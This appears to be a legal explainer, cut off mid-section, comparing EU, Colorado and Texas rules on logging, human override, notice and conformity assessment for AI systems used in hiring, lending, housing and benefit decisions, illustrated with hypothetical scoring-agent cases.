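# Logging, human override and pre-use requirements for consequential AI decisions under EU, Colorado and Texas law

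## The three laws and whom they bind

Employers, lenders, landlords and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make consequential decisions, which affect a person's access to something important, such as a job, loan, home or public benefit, or the terms on which the person gets it. Three recent laws bear on these decisions: the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* of 2025, and Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (*Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026). The laws take different approaches, so an employer may have many duties under one and almost none under another.

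In a hypothetical case, a company advertises for a warehouse supervisor. An AI agent opens each application, compares the work history with the job description, looks up the applicant's safety certificates in a public register and writes a score from 0 to 100. One applicant scores 38, and a recruiter who sees only the ranked list sends a rejection the same afternoon. What the company had to do before the agent read the application, what it must keep afterwards and whether anyone could have set the score aside depend mostly on where the job is.

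### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, calling other software tools and taking actions with little direction at each step. The company in this example is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Whoever made the agent and offers it to others is its provider under EU law and its developer under Colorado and Texas law.

The definitions in all three laws are broad enough to cover AI agents without naming them. The EU definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Texas definition uses similar wording. Colorado regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that people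 use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The Colorado definition is wider than the other two because it does not require the software to learn or infer, but narrower because it covers only software that processes personal data. An agent that reads a CV and writes a score meets all three definitions.

A log is a record of events that the system writes automatically while it runs. Here it might include the time the agent opened the application, its query to the register, the register's answer and the score. A decision record is a fuller file, drawn from logs and from what people wrote down, that shows how one decision about one person was made. A person overrides an AI output by disregarding, changing or reversing it. For example, a recruiter who read the whole application and invited the applicant to interview despite the score of 38 would have overridden the agent. A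 prior requirement is anything that must be done before a system is sold or used, or before a decision takes effect, such as testing the software or telling applicants about it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU product-safety regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Much of its vocabulary comes from the law on goods. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines "placing on the market", "recall" and the CE marking, which a maker uses to show that a product conforms to EU rules. But the Act's stated aims are wider than those of most product law and include protecting fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

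The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which are AI systems in categories the Act lists, such as recruitment tools. Many of these duties fall on the provider, before any employer has bought the product. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. One requirement, in the European Commission's *Article 12* text, is that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Another, in the Commission's *Article 14* text, is that the design lets the people overseeing the system disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

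The employer has its own duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the warehouse is in Lyon, the employer must assign oversight of the agent to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the agent at the workplace, and tell the applicant that a high-risk system is in use. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

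The Act binds providers anywhere in the world that put systems on the EU market, and deployers based in the EU. It also binds providers and deployers based elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A recruitment agency in Dallas that scores candidates for a client in Dublin comes under the Act because the client uses the scores in Ireland.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave some of the work to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now solely supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It has the same role for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Many agents run on general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises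 a scoring agent sold by the company that trained its model, while a national authority generally supervises one that a recruitment-software firm built on another company's model. The rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, a right listed in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, until December 2027 for recruitment tools, so the employer in Lyon does not have to meet them yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements came late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

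### Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act

Colorado's act is part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice. The act does not require a product to pass an assessment before it goes on sale. The developer's main task is to give deployers documentation on intended uses, known limitations and appropriate human review. Most of the remaining provisions cover how deployers deal with the people whose cases they decide.

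The duties apply to "covered ADMT", which is automated decision-making technology that an organisation uses to materially influence a consequential decision. An output materially influences a decision when it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking candidates. The score of 38 qualifies because the recruiter had no other information to base the decision on.

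For a warehouse in Denver, the company must give clear and conspicuous notice before it uses the agent in the decision. A prominent public notice close to the application form is enough. The rejection is an adverse outcome, Colorado's term for a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces an opportunity or service, or that offers materially worse terms. Within 30 days the company must describe the decision and the agent's role in it in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and can request meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision and not default to the AI output. The company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which leaves the extent of the duty unclear. The company must keep, for at least three years, records that demonstrate its compliance.

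The act binds developers and deployers that do business in Colorado, whatever their size, including nonprofit organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Insurers that comply with Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms are exempt in their insurance business, and most of the act does not apply to health-care organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA. Neither exemption extends to hiring, so a hospital that rejects a job applicant based on an agent's score has the same duties as the warehouse company.

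"Consumer" has an unusually wide meaning in the Colorado law. It includes employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by a business there. A Kansas resident who applies for the Denver warehouse job therefore has the same rights as an applicant who lives nearby.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act. It creates no new right for individuals to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Existing rights remain, so an applicant who suspects racial discrimination can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law, and the court would divide fault between developer and deployer. The attorney general must also write rules to fill in the statute, and these may change who has duties. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reported that the August draft would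 extend obligations to "midstream" developers, apparently firms between the original maker and the deployer. The rules were still an interim draft in late October, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions went beyond the statute.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page traces the state's present law to a 2024 AI Act on algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. Colorado never implemented that act, and the legislature replaced it in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new act dropped the earlier one's risk-management and impact-assessment duties. Any guide that lists Colorado duties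 for "high-risk systems" is therefore out of date.

### The Texas act

For private companies, the Texas act is mostly a list of prohibited uses of AI, and most of the prohibitions depend on intent. The prohibition relevant to employers bars developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as a racial group or people with disabilities. A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent. If the warehouse is in Houston and the company has no such intent, the act does not require it to keep logs, provide an override or send a notice. The act's disclosure duty applies to government agencies whose AI systems interact with consumers and to health-care providers that use AI in treatment.

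The act nonetheless applies to anyone who does business or advertises in Texas, makes a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. It also overrides city and county rules on AI.

As in Colorado, the attorney general enforces the act and individuals cannot sue under it. State agencies can also sanction their licence holders, but only after a finding of violation and on the attorney general's recommendation. The attorney general must provide an online complaint form for consumers, and a complaint submitted through it allows a formal demand for information about the system. Unlike Colorado's definition of "consumer", the Texas definition excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context, so the rejected applicant seems to fall outside it. The ban on intentional discrimination still protects the applicant because it refers to protected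 classes, not consumers.

### Employers that build their own agent

The company so far has bought its agent, but many organisations build their own on top of a general-purpose model, and the three laws treat them differently. Under the EU Act, a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, and "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. An employer in Lyon that built its own scoring agent would therefore owe the provider's duties, including conformity assessment, as well as the deployer's.

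In Colorado the same employer would be only a deployer, because the definition of "developer" excludes those who build ADMT for internal purposes and do not make it available to others. The company that supplied the underlying model also falls outside the definition if its model became part of a covered ADMT without its actual knowledge, or if an unaffiliated customer changed the use for which the company had offered the system. In Texas a developer is someone whose system is offered to others in the state, so an employer with a purely internal tool is probably only a deployer. The distinction matters little there, since the ban on intentional discrimination covers both developing and deploying.

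### The three duties compared

| Duty | EU AI Act | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Automatic logs (Art. 12), which the deployer keeps for at least six months (Art. 26(6)) | No automatic logs; compliance records for at least three years (§ 6-1-1703) | None (ch. 552) |
| Human override | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse outputs (Art. 14(4)(d)) | Human review on request after an adverse outcome (§ 6-1-1705) | None (ch. 552) |
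| Prior requirements | Conformity assessment before sale (Art. 43); notice to workers before use (Art. 26(7)) | Notice before use (§ 6-1-1704(1)) | None for private employers; AI disclosure by agencies and health-care providers (§ 552.051) |

Of the three laws, only the EU Act contains logging, human override and pre-use requirements in full. Colorado has a lighter version of each. It requires records instead of automatic logs, a review only if the applicant asks for one, and a notice where the EU requires an assessment of the product. Texas imposes none of these requirements on a private employer.

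Complying with the EU Act, the most demanding of the three, does not guarantee compliance with Colorado's law. A company that deleted its logs after six months could satisfy Article 26 but lack the records it needs in Colorado two years later to show what part the agent played in a rejection. Even if a recruiter has full power to override the agent, Colorado still requires the company to write to the rejected applicant within 30 days.

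## Which AI-assisted decisions are covered

Whether the duties in the EU and Colorado laws apply to an AI-assisted decision depends on what the decision is about, such as a job or a loan, and on how much the AI output affects the result. The Texas act has no category of high-risk systems, so neither test applies there.

### Fields on the EU list

Annex III of the EU Act lists eight areas and names particular uses within each. A system falls under the annex if its provider intends it for one of those uses. Software that plans a school's timetable, for instance, is used in education but falls outside the annex because timetabling is not a named use.

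In employment, the list includes systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also includes systems that help decide on promotion, dismissal or terms of work, allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or monitor performance. The category also covers self-employment, so it can include software a platform uses to assign deliveries to freelance couriers.

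In education, the named uses are deciding admissions, evaluating learning, judging what level of education a person should receive and watching for cheating in tests. In essential services, they include assessing people's creditworthiness and, for life and health insurance, assessing risk and setting prices. They also include deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, whether to reduce or reclaim them, and how urgently to respond to emergency calls and patients.

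Three areas involve state power: law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. They include systems that assess a person's risk of offending, help officials examine asylum claims or help judges apply the law to facts. The remaining areas are biometrics, such as emotion recognition, and critical infrastructure, which rarely involves decisions about individuals.

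A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. But an employer that sets up a general-purpose assistant to filter job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, even if the assistant was not sold for hiring.

### Fields on Colorado's list

Colorado's act names seven "covered domains" in broader terms. The table compares them with the EU list.

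| Field | EU Act (Annex III) | Colorado (§ 6-1-1701(6)) |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring, including self-employment | Work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship |
| Education | Admission, assessment, level of education, test monitoring | Enrolment and education opportunities |
| Housing | No separate entry | Lease or purchase of a home in Colorado |
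| Finance | Creditworthiness and credit scores | Financial and lending services |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover | All insurance, including claims |
| Health care | Eligibility for public health services; emergency triage | Health-care services |
| Public benefits | Eligibility, reduction, withdrawal and recovery | Essential government services and benefits, including renewals |
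| Police, borders and courts | Several named uses | No separate entry |

EU and Colorado coverage differs more in finance than it first appears. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, as proposed in August 2026, defined a financial or lending service to include current accounts, money transfers and cheque cashing. One of its examples was a bank closing a customer's account. The EU entry concerns creditworthiness, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that recommends closing accounts for some other reason.

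Colorado also covers decisions about price and other terms if those terms are reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny a person's access to something in a covered domain, or otherwise fundamentally alter it. A lender that approves every applicant but charges some an unaffordable rate could therefore be making consequential decisions. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect in January 2027, apply only to providing or denying a service, as Zweifel-Keegan notes. They also exclude insurance and government benefits.

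### What Colorado excludes

Colorado's law excludes some tools from its definition of ADMT and some activities from its definition of a consequential decision.

A tool is not ADMT if a person uses it solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The definition also excludes databases, calculators and spell-checkers. It excludes spreadsheets if they use no machine learning and a person has to analyse them.

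A chatbot that gives consumers information or recommendations is exempt if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in one. A bank's website assistant that explains different kinds of mortgage could qualify, but not if the bank configured it to pass an assessment of each customer to loan officers.

The act also excludes customer-service triage, routine scheduling and workflow management, but only if they do not materially influence access to a covered service. This exclusion adds little to the general test. If an agent sorts calls to a benefits office and causes some callers to miss a deadline, the office still has to ask whether the sorting affected their access. The exclusion for fraud prevention has no such condition, so it is much stronger.

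Insurers and health-care organisations have their own rules. An insurer that does not qualify for the insurance exemption must explain adverse outcomes to customers. Even exempt health-care organisations must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. If a hospital uses covered ADMT to decide who gets financial assistance, it must describe the decision and the information it relied on, and tell patients how to request a correction or human review. Health-care providers get the exemption only if they operate from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company treating Colorado patients from another state may not qualify.

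### When a listed EU system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) of the EU Act takes some listed systems out of the high-risk category. They must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The recitals explain that such a system has no impact on the substance of a decision, and so none on its outcome. The exemption applies if the provider intends the system to do at least one of four things:

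- Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicate applications.
- Improve the result of completed human work, for instance by polishing the language of a letter that a recruiter has written.
- Detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school could use such a system to check whether a teacher's marks had drifted from the teacher's usual pattern.
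- Prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or translating files.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its part in the decision, so none of these exemptions applies. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

The profiling rule settles most cases in which an agent assesses applicants, borrowers or benefit claimants. The warehouse agent evaluates a person when it compares their work history with a job description and scores them 38 out of 100, so an argument by its provider that the scores merely prepare for the recruiter's own assessment would fail.

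Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before selling the system, and must also register the system. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission missed that deadline. Examples would help most with borderline cases of profiling, such as software that extracts each applicant's years of experience without commenting on them. Such guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

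### Colorado's test of material influence

Under Colorado's act, an AI output must affect the outcome and be a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning one that is not too small to count. The act separately excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses. It also allows the attorney general to clarify the test with presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, and it could be more than de minimis even when other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, any factor that was not "substantial" was de minimis, and an output could fail to be substantial if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

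Suppose an employer weights an AI score at 20% and an interview at 80%. The score would almost certainly count under Standard 1, but under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the interview played a much larger role. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, warned that the choice of standard would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

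According to Crenshaw, the department's October draft adopted Standard 2. This reading of the statute is generous to businesses, because a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial, and the legislature used the lower threshold.

The October draft also created a presumption of material influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. In the August wording, the relevant outputs included ranks, scores, classifications, recommendations and predictions, as well as outputs that set a threshold or narrowed the options. An output that screened the information reaching the decision-maker could also count, even if the decision-maker never saw the output itself.

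A deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence that the output was a de minimis factor. Under Standard 2, the evidence could show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, reached an outcome that fitted it, and had the authority and expertise to decide. The October draft also accepted hard cut-offs that the deployer applied consistently, and other evidence recorded at the time.

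*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, though they were not yet final in early December. The adopted presumption applies when the deployer reviewed a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person before or during the decision. Evidence to rebut it now includes proof that the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary for an independent review.

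In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

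The final text may have dropped the condition that the output agree with the outcome. Staney quotes the presumption without it. The adopted rules also list a decision inconsistent with the output as rebuttal evidence, which would be unnecessary if such a decision already prevented the presumption from arising. But Standard 1 in the August notice included both the condition and this rebuttal evidence, so the list does not prove that the condition was dropped.

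### The dispute over the presumption

Business groups objected to the breadth of the proposed rules from the start. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in September that the rules could cover ordinary business activity the statute was not meant to reach, and that their definitions were broader than those in California's rules and the EU's data protection law.

Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber in October, objected specifically to the agreement condition, which he said "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer examined an application and independently reached the same conclusion as the software, and it would apply more often as the software became more accurate. Crenshaw also argued that it would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all. He asked the department to remove the condition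 and use the rebuttal factors as the test.

The objection about causation is correct, and the wording of Standard 2 made the problem worse. The statute requires an output to be more than a minimal factor and also to affect the outcome, but the August text of Standard 2 let a deployer rebut the presumption only by showing that the output was a minimal factor. For example, a bank might have weighed a credit score seriously but been certain to refuse the loan anyway because the applicant had no income. The statute would not cover that decision if the score did not affect the outcome, but the draft gave the bank no clear way to show this.

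Consumer advocates wanted stronger rules. The privacy organisation EPIC filed comments with two other groups in October, and one of its lawyers testified at the public hearing. There are good arguments for a broad test. If the applicant or the attorney general had to prove causation, they would often lack the evidence, because only the employer knows what its recruiter read before rejecting someone. A narrow test would also let a company escape the law by having an employee approve each output without further review.

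The presumption determines whether a company owes notice, an explanation and an opportunity for review. It does not establish that the company discriminated against anyone or made a bad decision. Applying it by mistake therefore means some paperwork for the company, but wrongly exempting a decision can leave a person unaware that software played any part in a rejection.

The rebuttal factors answer much of Crenshaw's objection, because a company whose reviewers reach their own conclusions can prove it. They also give companies a reason to review carefully, since a successful rebuttal takes the decision outside the act. But they do not fully separate independent judgment from the influence of the AI output. A manager with enough time, authority and expertise may still read a work sample less favourably after seeing a low score. The best evidence of independent judgment is one the manager recorded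 before seeing the output, which Standard 1 expressly listed and Standard 2 did not.

The rebuttal may be less useful to companies than the dispute suggests, because Colorado requires notice before a company uses covered ADMT in a decision, when nobody yet knows whether the reviewer will agree with the output. A company planning to rely on the rebuttal would have to omit the notice and hope that its evidence later held up. For most employers, giving everyone the notice is cheaper than taking that risk.

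If the department did drop the agreement condition, the Chamber gained very little. Crenshaw wanted narrower criteria in its place, but removing the condition without replacing it widens the presumption to cover every score a decision-maker sees, including scores the decision-maker rejects.

### What an agreement rate can prove

A reviewer can agree with a tool in 95 of 100 cases without rubber-stamping its answers. If each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 97.5% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree in about 95% of cases (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951).

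Agreement is even less informative when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, and a recruiter and an agent each pick one name at random. If they pick different people, they still both reject the other 98, so two assessors with no skill and no influence on each other can reach 98% agreement.

The five disagreements prove somewhat more, since they show that the reviewer could depart from the tool's output and sometimes did, but they don't show how the reviewer handled the other 95 cases. The reviewer may have studied every file or opened only the few with scores close to the cut-off.

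A company can learn more by having the reviewer judge the same 100 cases first without the tool's output and then with it. If the reviewer's agreement with the tool rises from 80 cases to 95, the reviewer must have changed at least 15 answers. A few of these changes may be second thoughts, but a shift of that size toward the tool's answers is strong evidence that the tool influenced the reviewer. If agreement is about 95 both times, the output probably changed few decisions.

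Even this experiment measures only the reviewer's general habits, while Colorado's test applies to one decision about one person. A rejected applicant may be among the 95 cases in which the reviewer agreed, and the rate cannot show whether the reviewer read that application. To show that, the company needs evidence from the case itself, such as which documents the reviewer opened, how long they spent on them and what reasons they wrote down.

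### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice set out a separate test under EU data protection law for how much an automated output matters in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to banks and other businesses. A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, it described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy.

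The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that it had made no decision because it only supplied the score and the bank decided on the loan.

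The Court relied partly on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. It also wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank generally could not because it did not have the information.

Under *SCHUFA*, a decision can be automated even when a person is involved at the end of the process. If a bank employee signs every refusal but almost always follows the score, the score is still an automated decision. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". As in Colorado, a high agreement rate does not prove reliance on the score, because a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score may be relying on its own evidence about the same people.

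The judgment does not change which systems are high-risk under the AI Act, and Annex III already lists credit-scoring systems. The judgment matters more in practice in fields that Annex III leaves out, because the GDPR is not limited to listed fields.

### Tenant screening

Colorado's act covers decisions about residential leases. It applies if a landlord's AI agent collects an applicant's rental history, income and court records, and its recommendation to refuse the application materially influences the decision. The act can also apply when the landlord accepts the applicant on worse terms. In one of the Colorado Department of Law's August examples, a landlord relied only on software to set a deposit of $2,500, when others had paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for an apartment of the same size. The proposed rules treated this as an adverse outcome.

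EU coverage is less certain because Annex III does not mention private renting. If the agent evaluates whether the applicant can afford the rent, it may count as a system for assessing creditworthiness. That entry is not limited to lenders, and the Act's recitals mention housing among the services that people can be denied because of a poor credit assessment. An agent that looks only at complaints from former neighbours would be hard to classify this way. Systems that help decide who qualifies for public housing assistance probably come under the separate entry for public benefits.

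The *SCHUFA* ruling may apply even where the AI Act does not. If landlords draw strongly on a score that a screening company calculated, the company has made an automated decision under the GDPR. Colorado instead puts the main duties on the deployer. In August, the Colorado Department of Law asked how to divide those duties when an outside vendor runs the software, including when a staffing agency operates the tool and an employer relies on its output.

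### An agent that summarises

An AI agent might read each job application and write half a page for the recruiter, with no score or recommendation. Colorado's law excludes tools that only summarise, and the EU AI Act exempts systems that only prepare for an assessment, so coverage under both laws depends on what the agent writes.

A summary that says an applicant has "limited leadership experience" evaluates the applicant, while one that says "two years as a shift supervisor, ending in 2024" reports a fact from the application. The August notice defined an inference as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the software reached, so the evaluation could bring the summary within Colorado's test. In the EU, it would probably count as profiling and make the agent high-risk. The two laws largely agree here, although Colorado's also requires the summary to materially influence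 the decision.

If an agent's summary omits an applicant's most relevant job, it could lead to a rejection even though it contains no opinion. The wording of Colorado's exclusion still seems to cover such an agent, because summarising always involves leaving things out. The exclusion does not cover an agent that also chooses which applications the recruiter sees, because that goes beyond summarising.

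### Ten applicants out of 87

Suppose an AI agent ranks 87 applicants and passes the top ten to a recruiter, who interviews them and hires one. The agent is high-risk under EU law because filtering applications is a listed use and ranking people by suitability is profiling. The classification stays the same however carefully the recruiter conducts the interviews.

In Colorado, coverage can differ from one applicant to another. The 77 people whom the agent filtered out have the clearest claim to it, because the agent's filtering alone kept them from being considered. The Colorado Department of Law used the same numbers in its August proposal and treated all 77 as having had adverse outcomes. To rebut the presumption, the employer would need evidence that a person had also reviewed their applications, or that each applicant failed a documented and consistently applied requirement, such as a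 forklift licence.

Whether the presumption applies to the nine candidates who were interviewed but got no offer depends on what the recruiter saw. If the agent sent the recruiter ten names in alphabetical order, its output favoured all nine, and the interviews explain their rejection. If the recruiter saw the agent's ranking and hired the top candidate, the presumption applies to the other nine, and the employer would need evidence from the interviews to rebut it.

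Colorado's act may cover software that only applies fixed "if-then" rules written by people. Crenshaw asked the state to confirm that such rules are not covered ADMT, but the statute has no such general exception, and its definition of ADMT does not require software to learn or infer. Under the EU Act, software that only carries out such rules is not an AI system. A program that rejects every applicant without a forklift licence could therefore be subject to Colorado's act but not the EU's.

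### Fraud detection

When a bank refuses a loan after its agent flags the application as probably fraudulent, the bank is probably outside the main duties of both the EU and Colorado laws, even if the flag was the only reason for the refusal. The EU's creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and Colorado excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. An honest applicant flagged by mistake therefore has less protection than one scored as a poor credit risk, although the GDPR may still help the flagged applicant in the EU.

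The exclusions are harder to apply if the bank uses one output for two purposes. If the bank also uses the agent's fraud score to raise interest rates for people the score does not flag, it is using the score to set the terms of credit. It would then be hard for a provider that intended this use to describe the system as one for detecting fraud, or for a Colorado bank to describe its pricing as fraud prevention.

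The EU exclusion for systems that detect financial fraud applies only to the entry on creditworthiness. The entry on public benefits has no such exclusion and expressly includes systems that authorities use to evaluate whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. An agent that flags claimants for suspected fraud so that an authority can stop their payments is therefore likely to be high-risk.

In Colorado, the fraud exclusion applies across all seven domains. The exclusion refers to controls "required under state or federal law", but it is unclear whether that phrase limits the whole exclusion or only the examples next to it. If it limits only the examples, a state agency could stop a family's food assistance because of an AI fraud flag, and this act would not require the agency to give the family any explanation.

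## What must be done before a system is used or a decision takes effect

A law can require something before a provider sells an AI system, before a deployer first uses it, or before a particular decision takes effect. For a hiring agent, that could mean testing it for bias, telling staff about it, or having a recruiter approve every rejection. The EU Act has extensive requirements before sale and some before first use, but it rarely requires anything before an individual decision. Colorado's law has one main prior requirement, a notice to the people affected. The Texas act has none for private employers.

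### Risk management before sale

Article 9 of the EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks from development until the system goes out of use. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It then estimates how likely and severe they are, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. After launch, it adds any risks that emerge from data on actual use.

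The warehouse agent could foreseeably mark down applicants with gaps in their work history, such as parents who stayed at home or people who were ill. The provider should first try to remove this risk through design, perhaps by having the agent ignore gaps. If that is not technically feasible, the provider should add controls, inform deployers of the remaining risk and, where appropriate, train them.

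The provider must also test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds set in advance. It might decide, for example, that removing a two-year gap from an application should change the score by no more than three points in 95% of tests. The Act sets no such figures. It requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", which leaves much to the provider's judgment. Technical standards could narrow that freedom, because a system that follows the official EU standards is presumed to comply.

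### Conformity assessment

A conformity assessment covers the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The provider carries out this assessment itself for nearly all systems in Annex III, including those for hiring, credit and public benefits.

The procedure in Annex VI of the text published by Osborne Clarke has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and keeps the file for ten years.

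Biometric systems are the exception. Unless their providers have fully applied official standards or specifications, they must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas.

Orrick reports that the AI Office will be responsible for conformity assessments of the systems it supervises, but the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limit this role to systems that need a third-party assessment. A company that sells a hiring agent built on a model it trained therefore still does its own conformity assessment.

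A CE marking on a hiring agent means its provider has declared it compliant, usually without a check by an independent body. The provider's own assessment is still useful to an employer, because the provider must state in the instructions the system's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Authorities can also demand the technical file later, and a provider with no real test results would have difficulty defending its declaration.

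### Registration

Before selling an Annex III system, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. The entry describes the system's purpose, the information it uses and, briefly, how it works. Most entries are public, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

Public authorities must register their use of a system, but private employers do not have to. A public authority must not use a system if it finds that the provider has not registered it.

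The Omnibus shortened the entry for a listed system that its provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules. The provider still states which exemption it relies on, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system. The European Parliament and Council justified the change as cutting costs, and national authorities can still request the full assessment. But a rejected applicant or a journalist who looks up the system will find the exemption without the reasoning, which makes a doubtful claim harder to spot.

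### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

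| Deployer | Use | Assessment required? |
|---|---|---|
| Private warehouse company | Hiring | No |
| City council | Hiring | Yes |
| Private bank | Credit scoring | Yes |
| Private bank | Hiring | No, unless it provides public services |
| Benefits agency | Eligibility for benefits | Yes |

The deployer describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer. It also explains how staff will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A benefits agency might find that its AI agent often misreads irregular earnings, and plan to have caseworkers handle claims from seasonal workers.

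The agency must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but it does not need the authority's permission to start using the system. Article 27 requires the agency to investigate and report, but does not forbid use if the assessment finds serious risks. The agency can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, but must update the information if circumstances change.

Many deployers will already have done part of this work in a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The Omnibus lets them refer to that document or copy sections of it. The AI Office must also provide a template, which the Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists among the planned guidance. A private employer that is exempt from Article 27 may still have to do the GDPR assessment, because the GDPR requires one when extensive automated evaluation of people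 leads to decisions that significantly affect them.

### Telling workers and applicants

The Act requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, but not to obtain their agreement. National law may require more. French law generally requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult the works council before introducing new technology.

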